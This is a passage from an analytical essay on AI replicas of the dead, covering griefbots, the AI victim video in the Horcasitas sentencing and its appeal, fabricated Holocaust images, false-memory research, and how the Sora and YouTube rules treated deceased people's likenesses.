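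Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the proposal. In the empty chair exercise the patient supplies the answers, but a replica's answers come from a language model and can be very upsetting. When Christi Angel used a replica of her dead partner, it generated a statement that he was "in hell", which distressed her deeply as a practicing Christian. The success of the empty chair is therefore a reason to run trials of replicas, but it is not evidence that they work.

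Hatherley and colleagues respond to the risk of dependence by arguing that doctors also prescribe addictive drugs, whose makers profit from repeat customers, and that regulation can manage the danger. This is a fair defense of a supervised treatment, but it gives little support to the products now on sale. A drug company normally has to show in trials that its drug works, while a griefbot company that avoids medical claims can usually start selling without any trials. Hatherley and colleagues do distinguish a patient whose therapist recommends a replica for a week from one who talks to it alone for hours every day.

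Undark (2024) describes one griefbot, from Seance AI, as meant for short-term use to provide closure, while another company tells customers that they will never have to say goodbye. A company may lose monthly payments when a customer gets closure and cancels. This gives it an incentive to encourage long use, but does not prove that any company has designed its product to do so. In Shi and DiFranzo's audit, 63 of the 93 services advertised comfort, healing or something close to treatment, and 40 of those 63 did not mention a crisis line or similar resource alongside the claim.

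### Can a family's distress justify a veto?

The case for letting close relatives forbid a replica starts from the harm to the relatives themselves. They are alive and plainly hurt, so the argument does not depend on whether the dead can be harmed. According to Asia News Network, Sun Mingxi, a senior judge at the Beijing Internet Court, gave a similar reason for the Chinese rule that lets relatives sue, saying that they may feel harmed themselves.

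But if a family's distress were enough to stop an AI video of a dead relative, it would also be enough to stop an accurate biography. Suppose a biography of a dead comedian reveals that he beat his first wife and describes his final illness in detail. His daughter finds it much more painful than any silly video. Very few people would accept her distress as a reason to stop the book, and the first wife may have waited decades for somebody to tell the truth.

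A supporter of the veto could limit it to cases of severe distress, but this does not help, because the biography causes more pain than the video. Limiting it to false depictions would spare the biography but still block historical novels and Costa's imagined scene. The most promising reply is that the biography has public value and the video has almost none. This seems right, but somebody other than the daughter would then have to weigh that value against her pain, so she would no longer have a veto.

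The biography still differs greatly from a realistic video sent to the daughter, because she can leave the book unread, while the video may start playing before she knows what it is. This part of the harm does not depend on AI, as the Costa clip showed, or on the material being false, since mailing her a page of the truthful biography every morning would also be cruel.

The video's realism probably adds to the harm. Angel knew that she was using an AI system and still felt she was talking to her partner. She had chosen to use it, and the studies by Manning and colleagues and by Li and Lan also looked only at willing users, so the effect on someone who receives a replica unasked is a guess. Still, a small "AI-generated" label probably would not spare the daughter much. The book tells her about things her father did, which she can check and dispute, whereas the video shows him doing something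 he never did. Costa also needed talent and rehearsal to make one scene, while a Sora user can keep making new clips in minutes.

A daughter's distress at being sent AI videos of her dead parent is a strong reason to give her a right not to receive them, with a quick way to block senders and tags. This is mainly because senders would lose almost nothing by stopping and could still show the videos to other people, whereas a biographer who needed her approval might have to abandon the book. Her distress is a weaker reason for removing the videos from everyone else's screens. US law does not clearly give her even the right not to receive them, because a thousand strangers who each send one tasteless clip may not individually behave outrageously enough for an emotional distress claim.

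Qiao Renliang's father heard about the videos from a relative, so blocking messages would not have helped him. He had grounds for removal beyond his distress, because a replica of his son had falsely reassured the parents in public and people were selling such clips. Sun suggested that nonprofit commemoration using public portraits may count as fair use in China, but that using a dead person's image to make money or attract views risks breaking the law. Under that approach, a father's pain counts heavily against a commercial clip but would not let him suppress every fan tribute.

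## Invented words and the historical record

Robin Williams's daughter and Qiao Renliang's father objected to videos that strangers had made. In Arizona in 2025, a family made the video, and the man who had killed their relative objected. Gabriel Horcasitas had shot Christopher Pelkey in a road rage confrontation in 2021. At the sentencing, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI version of her brother forgave Horcasitas in words she had written. No rights holder had reason to complain, but the worry was that the judge would give Wales's words the same weight as her brother's.

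The forgiveness speech was attributed speech, because the video presented Wales's words as Pelkey's own. The same hearing included a quotation, when Pelkey's brother read out a statement Pelkey had written. If Wales had told the judge that Pelkey often talked about forgiving people, she would have been paraphrasing him, and the judge could have asked how well she remembered. An actor playing Pelkey in a film would be dramatizing him. The lines might be just as invented, but the audience would know that someone else was saying them.

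In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), a case about a journalist accused of making up quotations, the U.S. Supreme Court observed that quotation marks indicate to readers that the words are the speaker's own and not an author's interpretation. People treat a familiar face and voice in much the same way, so a realistic replica can lead them to believe that the person said words that were invented.

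Historians have sometimes invented words for real people. Thucydides says near the start of his history of the Peloponnesian War that he composed speeches for it, keeping as close as he could to the general sense of what the speakers had said. Someone who sees a ten-second clip on a phone usually has no such explanation to consult.

### *State v. Horcasitas*

The first jury to try Horcasitas found him guilty, but a court threw out the verdicts because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. A second jury convicted him of manslaughter, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), which quotes the appeals court's opinion at length.

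Arizona law gives victims' families a lot of freedom in how they address the court at sentencing. Wales had struggled to write her own statement before she thought of writing one for her brother. Her lawyer, Jessica Gattuso, learned of the video the night before the hearing and hesitated because she had never heard of anyone doing this in an Arizona court. She went ahead because she thought it would affect everyone there, "including the shooter", according to OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses* (2025). WOKV reported that the defense lawyer, Jason Lamm, told ABC News nobody had warned him about the video.

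The AI figure began the video by explaining that it was a "version" of Pelkey "recreated through AI" from his picture and voice profile. The video included real footage of Pelkey. Wales's script then had the figure tell the court that this was "a true representation" of who he was, and tell Horcasitas, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives."

Judge Todd Lang said "I loved that AI" and called the forgiveness genuine. He knew the family had made the video, since he told them that they had let Chris Pelkey speak from his heart "as you saw it", according to PetaPixel's *Slain Man's AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025). But he also contrasted the family's demand for the maximum sentence with the video, saying, "I didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence." Wales had left sentencing out of the script, and the judge treated her omission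 as a sign of what her brother wanted.

Lang then imposed 10.5 years, the longest term available because the state had alleged no aggravating factors. He noted that this was more than the prosecutors wanted. WOKV reported that they had asked for 9.5 years, while Bot Mutiny reported nine. The defense had asked for seven.

On appeal, Horcasitas argued that the lifelike video had made imagined statements seem authoritative. The state and the family answered that the video was clearly credited to Wales and no different from other videos shown at sentencing, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026). The state also argued that the video was reliable because Wales had been close to her brother and the script was consistent with the statement he had actually written.

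On September 30, 2026, three judges of the Arizona Court of Appeals unanimously upheld the conviction but vacated the sentence. They compared the video with the evidence in *State v. Rose*, in which a sentencing court had seen photographs of a murdered police officer's children at his grave. Those photographs came close to the limit of what is fair, but they recorded a real event, whereas the AI video showed thoughts that came "from the imaginings of the victim's sister". The judges did not object to the real footage of Pelkey, but they objected that the synthetic part "erases the interpretive distance" between what the family believed he would have said and what he did say. Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*, calls this an attribution problem. The court pointed to the line about "a true representation" and wrote, "No disclaimer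 could cure that error."

That statement may be too broad. A future family could stop claiming that its video truly represents the victim and caption every shot "words by his sister". The court would probably still reject the video, because it also objected that the thoughts were imagined, but it would then need to explain more fully why the sister may read the same script aloud. A legal expert interviewed by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), more than a year before the appeals court ruled, thought judges could ask witnesses what the victim might have said. He also suggested that an experienced judge can be assumed to separate the emotion in such a video from its message. Lang's remark about the maximum sentence is a good reason to doubt that assumption.

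*Should a Killer's Victim Be Able to "Speak"*, a post republished by Libertarian Guide, defends AI statements with a reasonable argument: victim statements exist partly to remind the judge that the dead person was a unique human being, and AI builds on earlier technologies for doing so. But real footage, which the court allowed, already does this. AI added a speech by Pelkey about his killer, which no home video could contain.

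The court's finding that the video harmed Horcasitas is harder to assess. Lang heard a message of forgiveness and then imposed a longer sentence than the prosecutors requested, so it isn't obvious whether the video made him harsher or more lenient. The judges conceded that they could not tell precisely how it had affected the sentence. Perhaps it made Pelkey seem so generous that his death seemed to deserve a longer term. It may also have countered Lamm's argument, for the defense, that Pelkey started the confrontation. The script had Pelkey tell the judge that the courtroom had not portrayed him as he was, and nobody could cross-examine him about that.

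Wales says it is unfair to Lang to focus on one remark. She told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that he spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video once, though the opinion quotes several remarks about it. The hearing included many other statements, and CBS News reported that family and friends sent the judge nearly 50 letters echoing the video's message.

The published opinion binds trial judges in Arizona, but only when they sentence people. It would not stop a family from showing a similar video at a funeral. As of early October 2026, no date had been set for the resentencing, which Lang is due to conduct. Wales plans to read the script aloud herself, and told Gault that "Chris's sentiment does not change."

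### Invented victims and false scenes

Lang at least knew who had made the video and why, while people who see a fake historical photograph on social media often know neither.

In 2025, a Facebook post showed a curly-haired girl on a tricycle, identified as Hannelore Kaufmann, a 13-year-old from Berlin who had died at Auschwitz. There is no evidence that she existed. The Auschwitz Memorial, which publishes photographs and short biographies of real victims, warned that Facebook pages were imitating its posts with AI-generated faces and invented details. In August 2025, a BBC investigation traced many such images to spammers, some of them in Pakistan, who earned money from Facebook's payments to popular accounts. The spammers made pictures of prisoners playing violins and lovers meeting at camp fences because these drew clicks.

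Only about 39,000 registration photographs of Auschwitz prisoners survive, although roughly 1.1 million people died there. The SS sent most of the Jews who arrived straight to the gas chambers without registering or photographing them, so the missing portraits are part of the evidence of how the killing worked. An invented portrait like this hides that evidence, even if it is meant as a tribute to the many children whose faces nobody recorded. It also gives Holocaust deniers a fake to expose, which they can use to cast doubt on authentic photographs.

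In January 2026, German concentration camp memorials and other institutions published an open letter asking social media companies to act against such images without waiting for complaints, to label them, and to stop their makers from earning money. The last demand seems the most promising. Cutting off payments to an account removes the spammer's reason for making the pictures, and a platform can do it without first judging the historical merit of each image.

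Chatbots can also falsify history by attributing invented words to real people. UNESCO's *AI and the Holocaust* (2024) describes an app that let users talk to simulated historical figures, including Nazi leaders. The app's version of Joseph Goebbels falsely claimed that he had not been intentionally involved in the Holocaust and had tried to prevent violence against Jews. A student who knows she is using a chatbot may still assume that it draws on something Goebbels wrote.

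Fake footage of the civil rights movement has mostly been crude. Few adults would mistake the Sora clip of Martin Luther King Jr. making monkey noises for a real recording. A calm, plausible clip of King endorsing a policy he never discussed could do more damage to the historical record, since viewers would have less reason to check it.

### What doctored pictures do to memory

Psychologists began testing the effect of fake photographs long before generative AI. Kimberley Wade and colleagues (2002) showed 20 adults a doctored picture of themselves as children in a hot-air balloon. After three interviews over one to two weeks, half had some memory of a ride that never took place. This makes it somewhat more plausible that the griefbot user could not tell whether she had forgotten a windy day with her grandmother or the software had made it up.

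Research on memories of public events is more relevant to the concern about history. Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus (2007) showed 299 people in Italy photographs of the 1989 protest in Beijing's Tiananmen Square and a peaceful 2003 march in Rome against the Iraq war. Some participants saw altered versions, with a crowd added around the man facing the tanks in Beijing, or masked demonstrators and riot police added in Rome. Those who saw the altered Rome picture remembered the march as more violent and said they were less inclined to join future protests.

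Frenda and colleagues (2013) ran a much larger experiment on readers of the online magazine *Slate*. The 5,269 participants saw three real political events and one invented event, illustrated with a doctored photograph. About half said they remembered the invented event, and 27 percent said they had seen it happen on the news. These are large effects, but someone filling in an online survey may say "I remember that" when they only mean that it sounds familiar.

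AI can alter a picture and then turn it into a video. *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok, et al., 2024) tested how both steps affect memory in 200 people. Participants looked at original photographs and did an unrelated task. They then saw the photographs again unchanged, edited by AI, turned into AI videos, or edited and then turned into videos. The last group reported 2.05 times as many false recollections as the group that saw unchanged photographs, and their confidence in those recollections was 1.19 times as high. The photographs were new to the participants, so the result applies less clearly to events people have known about for decades. It may apply quite well to a teenager whose first view of a historical event is a fake clip.

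Not every study finds video especially powerful. Gillian Murphy and colleagues (2023) told 436 people about film remakes that did not exist, such as a version of *The Shining* starring Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie. On average, 49 percent of participants falsely remembered a remake, but short written descriptions worked as well as deepfake clips. A spammer who wrote a false caption under a real photograph might mislead people about as well as one who generated a video. The case for special rules on AI footage is stronger if it rests on how little the footage costs to make and how much it looks like evidence than if it rests on a unique power over memory.

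### Whether labels help

A clear label may not stop a fake photograph from influencing what people believe about an event. Robert Nash (2018) showed people doctored photographs that added protesters and unrest to the 2012 Olympic torch relay and to the 2011 wedding of Prince William and Kate Middleton. In one experiment, some participants saw the fake picture with a written disclaimer. In two others, some saw a version so badly edited that the manipulation was obvious. The photographs had small effects on some of the participants' beliefs about the events, and the effects were about the same when people could tell that the picture was fake. Nash suggested that a picture makes an event easier to imagine and more familiar, and that people may later mistake this familiarity for knowledge.

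Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky (2026) found something similar with deepfakes. In three experiments, they showed several hundred participants a video of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some participants received a warning that the video was fake, but many of them still relied on it when judging the person's guilt, including some who said they believed the warning.

This research makes the Arizona court's skepticism about disclaimers more plausible. Lang, like Clark and Lewandowsky's participants, knew he was watching something artificial and still drew conclusions from its content. But this is one judge's reaction rather than an experiment, and he also had information about Pelkey from people who had known him.

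Labels may also affect how people see unlabeled material. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that when warnings appeared on some false news headlines, people rated the false headlines without warnings as slightly more accurate, apparently because they assumed someone had checked them. A platform that labels half its fake historical photographs could make the other half more convincing.

Labels are still worth using. They give viewers a starting point for tracing a clip's source, and they help teachers identify mistakes that need correcting. But "AI-generated" gives viewers very little information. The caption "Stacey Wales wrote these words" would have made Wales's video more informative, because the audience was most likely to be mistaken about whose thoughts they were hearing, though even that caption would help only while it stayed attached to the clip.

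### The case for reconstruction

A rule against all artificial recordings of the dead would also be a loss for history. No audio exists of much that people said and wrote in the past, and a voice can hold the attention of people who would never read the transcript.

In 2018, *The Times* of London and the speech company CereProc produced audio of the address that President John F. Kennedy was due to give in Dallas on the day he was killed. They used his prepared text and built the voice from 831 recordings. They had to guess at his pauses and emphasis, and he might have departed from the text, but a skeptical listener can compare every sentence with the surviving script.

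A real text can also mislead if the setting is false. *In Event of Moon Disaster*, made at MIT by Francesca Panetta and Halsey Burgund, shows a synthetic President Nixon announcing that the Apollo 11 astronauts will die on the moon. His speechwriter William Safire had prepared that speech in case they were stranded. Panetta and Burgund combined it with NASA footage to teach people about deepfakes, and explained the deception to their audience. Without that explanation, a clip of the speech would quote Safire's text accurately but falsely show Nixon delivering it in 1969.

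Museums can use recorded answers instead of generated words. For *Dimensions in Testimony*, the USC Shoah Foundation filmed Holocaust survivors answering hundreds of questions each. When a visitor asks a question, software looks for the recorded answer that fits best. The visitor gets some of the feeling of a conversation, and every sentence comes from the survivor. The software may mislead visitors by picking an answer to a slightly different question, but it cannot invent testimony. People have to record their answers while they are alive, so a museum that wants to interview someone who died in 1890 has only documents to work from.

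Documentary makers have long used actors where no words survive, and this remains a good option because audiences understand it. A director who wants to show two prisoners talking in a camp can film a reenactment without creating something that a stranger could pass off as archive footage. The reenactment may be just as wrong as an AI depiction about what the prisoners said, but it protects the historical record.

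The Archival Producers Alliance, a group of people who find and license old material for documentaries, published voluntary guidelines on generative AI in September 2024. The group asks filmmakers to look for primary sources before generating anything, to tell audiences when they are seeing or hearing synthetic material, and to take particular care when simulating real people. It also recommends keeping records of what a production generated and how, much as productions list the music they use. These rules are sensible, but a professional code doesn't bind spammers, and the statutory exemptions for documentaries don't generally depend on following one.

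The record-keeping advice has received less attention than on-screen disclosure, but it may matter more in the long run. A caption can disappear when someone shares a clip from a film, but if the production has deposited its records with an archive, a researcher in 2070 can still find out that a recording is synthetic.

### Anthony Bourdain's voice in *Roadrunner*

Morgan Neville's documentary *Roadrunner* (2021) is about Anthony Bourdain, the chef and television presenter who died by suicide in 2018. The film predates the guidelines but is a good test of them. In one scene the artist David Choe begins to read an email from Bourdain, and the voice changes to Bourdain's own as he asks his friend whether he is happy. Bourdain had written those words but never recorded them. Neville told *The New Yorker* that he had given a software company about a dozen hours of recordings to synthesize Bourdain's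 voice, and that he had used it for three passages. He said viewers would probably not work out which the others were, and he joked about holding a documentary ethics panel later.

Neville's defense was that he put no words in Bourdain's mouth. That is a real difference from the Arizona video, and by the definition used here the email was a quotation, not attributed speech. If Choe had read the whole message himself in the documentary, no one would have objected.

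But the synthetic voice added a tone that the email did not specify. Someone reading a private message has to guess whether it is weary, joking or hurried. Neville chose a tone for viewers who were looking for clues to why Bourdain killed himself. Many would reasonably have thought that he had said the line aloud to somebody, and that they were hearing how he felt. Neville could have prevented this with a caption or by letting Choe finish reading the email. *Roadrunner* is therefore faithful to the written record but fails the guidelines' test of openness with the audience.

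*The Andy Warhol Diaries* (2022), a Netflix series, did almost the same thing with much less trouble. Its director, Andrew Rossi, used an AI version of Warhol's voice to read from diaries that Warhol had dictated to his friend Pat Hackett. The series disclosed the AI voice and said that the Andy Warhol Foundation had given permission. The reading still added an interpretation of the text, and research on labels suggests that its tone may have influenced viewers despite the disclosure. But viewers knew that the words came from the diaries and that the performance was new, so they could discount the performance if they wanted to.

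### Why permission does not make a depiction accurate

Neville also defended the Bourdain voice by saying he had permission. He told *GQ* he had checked with Bourdain's widow and literary executor, and that they had said "Tony would have been cool with that." Ottavia Busia, who was separated from Bourdain but still married to him when he died, wrote on Twitter that she was not the one who had said so. Neville later said he had the blessing of the estate and Bourdain's literary agent.

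If everyone had agreed, the estate could have licensed the email, because copyright in a letter normally belongs to its writer and passes to the heirs. It could also have promised not to object to the voice. But it could not have known how Bourdain would have read the line, so viewers could not have learned that from its agreement. Consent settles whether someone with a legal interest can complain, while accuracy depends on evidence about the dead person, which the rights holder may not have. For example, a company that bought an actor's likeness decades after his death may know less about him than a biographer it refuses to help.

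Wales had better evidence than most rights holders. She had known her brother all his life, and he had left a written statement that supported her script. She may well have been right that he would have forgiven Horcasitas. The appeals court found that her belief, however sincere, was not his statement, but it did not find that the belief was wrong.

Permission from Goebbels's heirs would not have made the chatbot's false statements about him true. An estate's approval can even make a false depiction more persuasive, because people assume the family would have corrected mistakes. That assumption has some basis, since relatives do catch errors that strangers miss, but relatives also have reputations to protect and sometimes licenses to sell.

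An estate's control can also make a film less faithful to the historical record, as it did when Ava DuVernay had to invent King's speeches for *Selma*. David Oyelowo delivered them in his own voice, and audiences knew they were watching an actor. A director in the same position today could have a replica of King deliver the invented speeches. Even if the estate approved every line, the replica would be delivering speeches King never gave.

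## What AI companies and platforms allow

A director who wants a replica of Martin Luther King Jr. to deliver invented speeches needs software to generate the video and usually a website to show it. The companies that run these services can refuse uses that the law allows or permit uses for which an estate might sue. Few disputes reach a judgment, so company rules often determine what the public sees. The best-documented example is OpenAI's handling of depictions of dead people in Sora, its video generator.

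### Sora from launch to closure

OpenAI released Sora 2 on September 30, 2025, with an app for making and sharing short videos. Users could use a living person's likeness only after that person opted in by recording a "cameo", a sample of their face and voice, and choosing who could use it. OpenAI promised in *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) that people could withdraw permission at any time and see every video that included them, even other users' unpublished drafts.

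OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) listed a block on public figures and on any real person who had not recorded a cameo. The card does not mention the dead, though taken literally the block would have covered them, since they cannot record cameos. But the app let users make fake footage of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy, Malcolm X and the singer Kurt Cobain, WBHM reported. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to PCMag that the company allowed videos of historical figures, according to Android Authority.

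OpenAI had tested its filters with thousands of prompts designed to get around them. The filters stopped 98.4 percent of sexual content that used someone's likeness. The published results have no category for other misuse of a likeness, such as a fake video of King shoplifting.

The company changed its position twice in the next three weeks. On October 8, after Robin Williams's daughter asked people to stop sending her videos of him, OpenAI offered an opt-out, which allows a use until someone entitled to object does so. Representatives of "recently deceased" public figures could ask the company to block those figures' likenesses, but it did not explain what "recently" meant, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025). IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Tightens Sora Rules on Dead-Celeb Clips* pointed out that Williams had died in 2014 and King in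 1968. Even a ten-year cutoff would have excluded both men.

On October 16, OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company had paused videos of King. In their joint statement, they repeated the opt-out without the word "recently". They acknowledged free speech interests in depicting historical figures but said that the person or their family should have the final say over a likeness. An opt-out gives families that control only after strangers have started making videos. There was also no formal process for opting out, according to an anonymous source cited in The A.V. Club's *You can't make "disrespectful" videos of Martin Luther King Jr. in Sora*.

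Four days later, after the actor Bryan Cranston had alerted his union, SAG-AFTRA, to possible abuses, OpenAI announced that all artists, performers and other individuals could decide whether and how users simulated them. It also promised to block well-known fictional characters from its public feed, NPR (2025) reported. But users could still generate depictions of dead celebrities, according to No Film School's *Sora 2 Bans Celebrity Deepfakes After SAG, Bryan Cranston Complaints*.

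The most likely explanation is legal risk. A studio can sue over its characters anywhere in the country under federal copyright law, while an heir's claim depends on where the dead person lived and which state's exemptions apply. Kristelia García, a law professor at Georgetown, told NPR that there may be "little legal downside to just letting things ride" until somebody complains.

OpenAI's Sora rules, updated on March 23, 2026 in *Creating with Sora safely*, let users turn photographs of family and friends into videos after attesting that the people pictured had consented. A widow could not truthfully attest to this for a picture of her late husband unless he had agreed before he died, and the rules had no alternative for heirs. The rules also blocked music that imitated "living artists", but this did not cover dead singers. They did not mention the October opt-out, so an executor reading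 them would not have learned of it.

The next day OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora. The company wanted to narrow its focus and save computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), so the decision is not evidence that the complaints about depictions of dead people succeeded. The app and website shut down on April 26. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, outside developers would lose access on September 24, and the company would permanently delete users' data.

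OpenAI's shutdown of the Sora app (Field, 2026, *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*) did not remove clips that people had already copied to other sites. Civil society groups complained that it left people without redress for continuing harm. OpenAI had said that its internal search tools could trace a video back to Sora. It is unclear whether those tools will still work once the company has deleted its users' data, so an estate that finds an old clip in 2027 may have no way to learn who made it.

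Sora may also return under a plan reported in The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* (October 2026). According to a Chinese summary, IT之家's *消息称OpenAI计划“复活”Sora* (2026), OpenAI was negotiating to hand the model to a startup that would offer it as a professional film tool. The October 2025 opt-out applied only to Sora, and OpenAI has not said publicly whether a new operator would have to honor earlier requests, so King's estate might have to ask again.

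### OpenAI's rules since Sora

OpenAI still sells tools that generate images and voices. Two sets of rules govern them, and neither mentions the dead.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit using someone's likeness without their consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity." This rule resembles the deception test in Washington's replica law. An obvious cartoon of a dead comedian would pass, and a realistic video with a clear label might too.

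OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated a week earlier, are stricter. Users may not reproduce the likeness or voice of "any person" without "express consent and all necessary rights", even if no one is deceived. If "any person" includes the dead, a teacher may not generate a portrait of Abraham Lincoln, because he never consented. If it means only the living, the terms give a dead person's family no protection. A third reading is that heirs can consent for the dead, but the terms don't state this or explain what an heir would have to prove.

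Some of the rules have consequences for the dead that OpenAI may not have had in mind:

- The ban on political campaigning would stop a campaign from using OpenAI's tools to imitate a dead president in an advertisement, even in states whose replica laws would allow it.
- OpenAI normally promises to cover business customers' costs if someone sues over intellectual property in the tool's output. It excludes Prompt-to-Voice, which makes synthetic voices from written descriptions. A company that used it to imitate a dead singer would have to pay for its own defense.
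- The likeness rules refer to images and voices. They do not clearly cover a chatbot that imitates a dead person's writing, and a mourner who builds one for private use is not deceiving anybody.

OpenAI had tried an opt-out before Sora. When it relaxed its rules on images of public figures in March 2025, it let people ask not to appear. Joanne Jang, who then led its work on model behavior, explained the policy in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, and a commenter asked about opt-outs for "normal" figures. Those are harder to offer, because software can recognize a famous name in a prompt but can't recognize a private person unless somebody supplies a picture of them.

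Name filters may have limits even for the famous, as the allegations about Presley's voice in the Suno lawsuit suggest.

### YouTube's rules for uploaded videos

A company that makes an AI generator can refuse to create a replica of a dead person. A host such as YouTube usually deals with a replica only after someone uploads it, and the video may have come from any generator.

Since June 2024, people have been able to ask YouTube to remove AI-generated videos that simulate their face or voice. The person depicted must normally make the request, but YouTube makes an exception if that person has died, according to AndroGuider's *YouTube Now Allows Users to Request Removal of AI-Generated Content* (2024). The imitation must be realistic, and the uploader gets some time to edit or remove the video before YouTube reviews the complaint. When YouTube introduced the rule, it said it would also consider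 whether a video was parody or satire, and whether it showed a well-known person committing a crime or endorsing a product.

YouTube treats complaints about AI likenesses as privacy complaints, so its exception for the dead can give a family more recourse than American privacy law usually does. A schoolteacher's daughter, for example, does not need to show that her father's face had commercial value or that he died in a state that protects the likenesses of the dead. But she has to find the video, and YouTube can decide to leave it up.

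YouTube offers some living people much more help through its likeness detection tool, which searches uploads for a participant's face. The tool works much like Content ID, YouTube's system for finding copyrighted songs and films. YouTube first offered it to creators in its partner program, then added a pilot group of government officials, journalists and political candidates, as it announced in *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists*.

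According to AIR Media-Tech's *YouTube AI Policy 2026* (2026), participants enroll by verifying their identity with Google, which builds a biometric reference from the check. Possible matches then appear in a queue, where the participant can request removal, make a copyright claim or leave the video alone. YouTube does not delete matches automatically.

Someone who has already died cannot pass an identity check, so an estate apparently has to search by hand for videos that the tool would find for a living actor. An estate that owns the actor's films can use Content ID to find copied footage, but Content ID would not find a newly generated face.

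The table compares OpenAI's successive rules with YouTube's complaint process. "Not stated" means that the rule or announcement is silent on the point.

| Rule | Are the dead mentioned? | Who may object for them? | What must that person show? | What does the company offer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora at launch, September 30, 2025 | No | Not stated | Not stated | Filters and a way to report videos |
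| Sora opt-out, October 8, 2025 | Yes, public figures who are "recently deceased"; no cutoff stated | Authorized representatives and estate owners | Not stated | A block on new videos |
| Sora opt-out, October 16, 2025 | Yes, with no limit on time since death | Authorized representatives and estate owners | Not stated | A block on new videos |
| Sora rules, March 23, 2026 | No | Not stated | Not stated | Filters and a way to report videos |
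| OpenAI's general rules, November 2026 | No | Not stated | Not stated | A ban on some uses; users who break it can lose access |
| YouTube privacy complaints | Yes, as an exception to the rule that people complain for themselves | Someone acting for the dead person | That the video realistically imitates the person | Review and possible removal |

OpenAI made its clearest promise to the families of dead people on October 16, when it offered an opt-out in a social media post about one man. The company's formal rules contained no procedure for estates to follow at any point in this period.

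### An audit of 93 memorial and replica services

Shi and DiFranzo audited 93 services and found that relatives get little help in objecting to a griefbot. They also examined consent, deletion and the source of a replica's words. Of the 93 services, 53 were for remembering or simulating dead people, including 24 memorial sites with no chatbot or talking avatar. Another 17 were for pets. The other 23 were companion apps and general tools for copying a voice, face or personality, which customers may later use to imitate someone who has died.

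The table shows how many services had "thin" public information, meaning it was missing, ambiguous or too generic for an outsider to work out what would happen.

| Subject | All (93) | Dead people (53) | Pets (17) | Companion apps and general tools (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent, or authority to create the replica | 82 | 51 | 17 | 14 |
| How to object or get redress | 82 | 49 | 15 | 18 |
| How to delete or export the replica | 77 | 45 | 12 | 20 |
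| Where the replica's words come from | 44 | 19 | 6 | 19 |

Of the 93 services, 65 either left it unclear whether the person depicted had agreed or simply took the customer's word for it. Another 17 explained this adequately but did not describe what happens if relatives disagree, bringing the total to 82. It is fair to expect a company that re-creates people's parents to address such disagreements. But it would be wrong to conclude that 82 services ignore consent, since 14 of the 93 were designed mainly for people who record themselves before they die.

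The weak results on deletion and export matter most when a company closes. Only 15 services offered a clear way to export everything, while 53 offered partial export and 25 offered none. A family may keep the original recordings but still lose the talking replica, because it runs on the company's software. Sora's users faced a similar problem when OpenAI gave them notice to download their videos.

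With only one main coder, nobody knows how often a second person would have classified the same page differently. Shi and DiFranzo checked whether doubtful cases were driving the results by removing the 20 services about which they were least confident. Of the remaining 73, 64 were thin on consent or authority, 62 on objection and 58 on deletion or export. These proportions are close to the originals:

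- Consent or authority: 88 percent in both groups
- Objection or redress: 85 percent, compared with 88 percent
- Deletion or export: 79 percent, compared with 83 percent

This suggests that the pattern does not depend on a few obscure websites, but it does not test whether the definition of "thin" was too strict. The search relied mainly on English terms and pages, so the audit is a poor guide to China, which has a busy market in replicas of the dead. The researchers read only public documents and did not open accounts, send complaints or try to delete anything.

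Shi and DiFranzo argue more broadly from the audit that the authority to run a replica must stay traceable as the replica changes hands. In their view, it is not enough for a company to check consent once, when a customer uploads the material.

Suppose a woman records herself for a voice replica in 2027 and agrees that her children may hear her stories. She dies in 2029, and her son takes over the account. In 2031 the company installs a new model that can discuss the news in her voice. Another company buys the service in 2033, and in 2034 the son posts a clip in which she appears to endorse a candidate for mayor. Her 2027 agreement did not clearly cover the new model, the sale or the clip. Her daughter objects to the clip, but she cannot show that it went beyond their mother's consent unless somebody kept a record of what their mother agreed to.

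Shi and DiFranzo want each replica to carry a record of who made it, whether the person depicted took part, and what right or relationship supports it. The service should also distinguish recorded words from those the model generated. Someone who objects should be able to learn what evidence to send, whether the company will pause the replica in the meantime, who decides, and how to appeal.

The obvious weakness of a written record is that a customer can lie in it, for example by claiming to be a dead man's son. But the false statement gives the real son something definite to disprove, which he wouldn't have if the company had never asked. Cost may be the greater difficulty. A startup with three employees cannot easily run an appeals process, and nobody has tested whether families would use one.

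The proposal also works better for AI memorial services than for apps like Sora. A company that charges a family every month knows who its customer is and can ask for documents. The record would be useful for a public clip only if it stayed attached to the clip, and users can remove a file's hidden data or crop out its watermark.

### Who bears the cost of watching

Under an opt-out, somebody has to notice that a generator can imitate the dead person, find out whom to contact, prove their authority and check that the block works. They then have to repeat this process for the next generator. A request to OpenAI did not bind Google or xAI, which continued to develop their own AI video products when OpenAI closed Sora.

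Opting out takes much less work for some families than for others. Suppose there are 20 popular generators. An agency that represents 270 dead celebrities can send each company one letter listing all the names, or less than a tenth of a letter per client. A schoolteacher's widow has to send 20 letters for one man. She may also have to give each company his photograph so that its software can recognize him, even though she wants his likeness left alone. PC Gamer raised the same concern after the King announcement, asking who gets protection from "synthetic resurrection" and who doesn't. Protection under an opt-out depends on how well organized a dead person's representatives are, which has little to do with how badly a video might hurt anyone.

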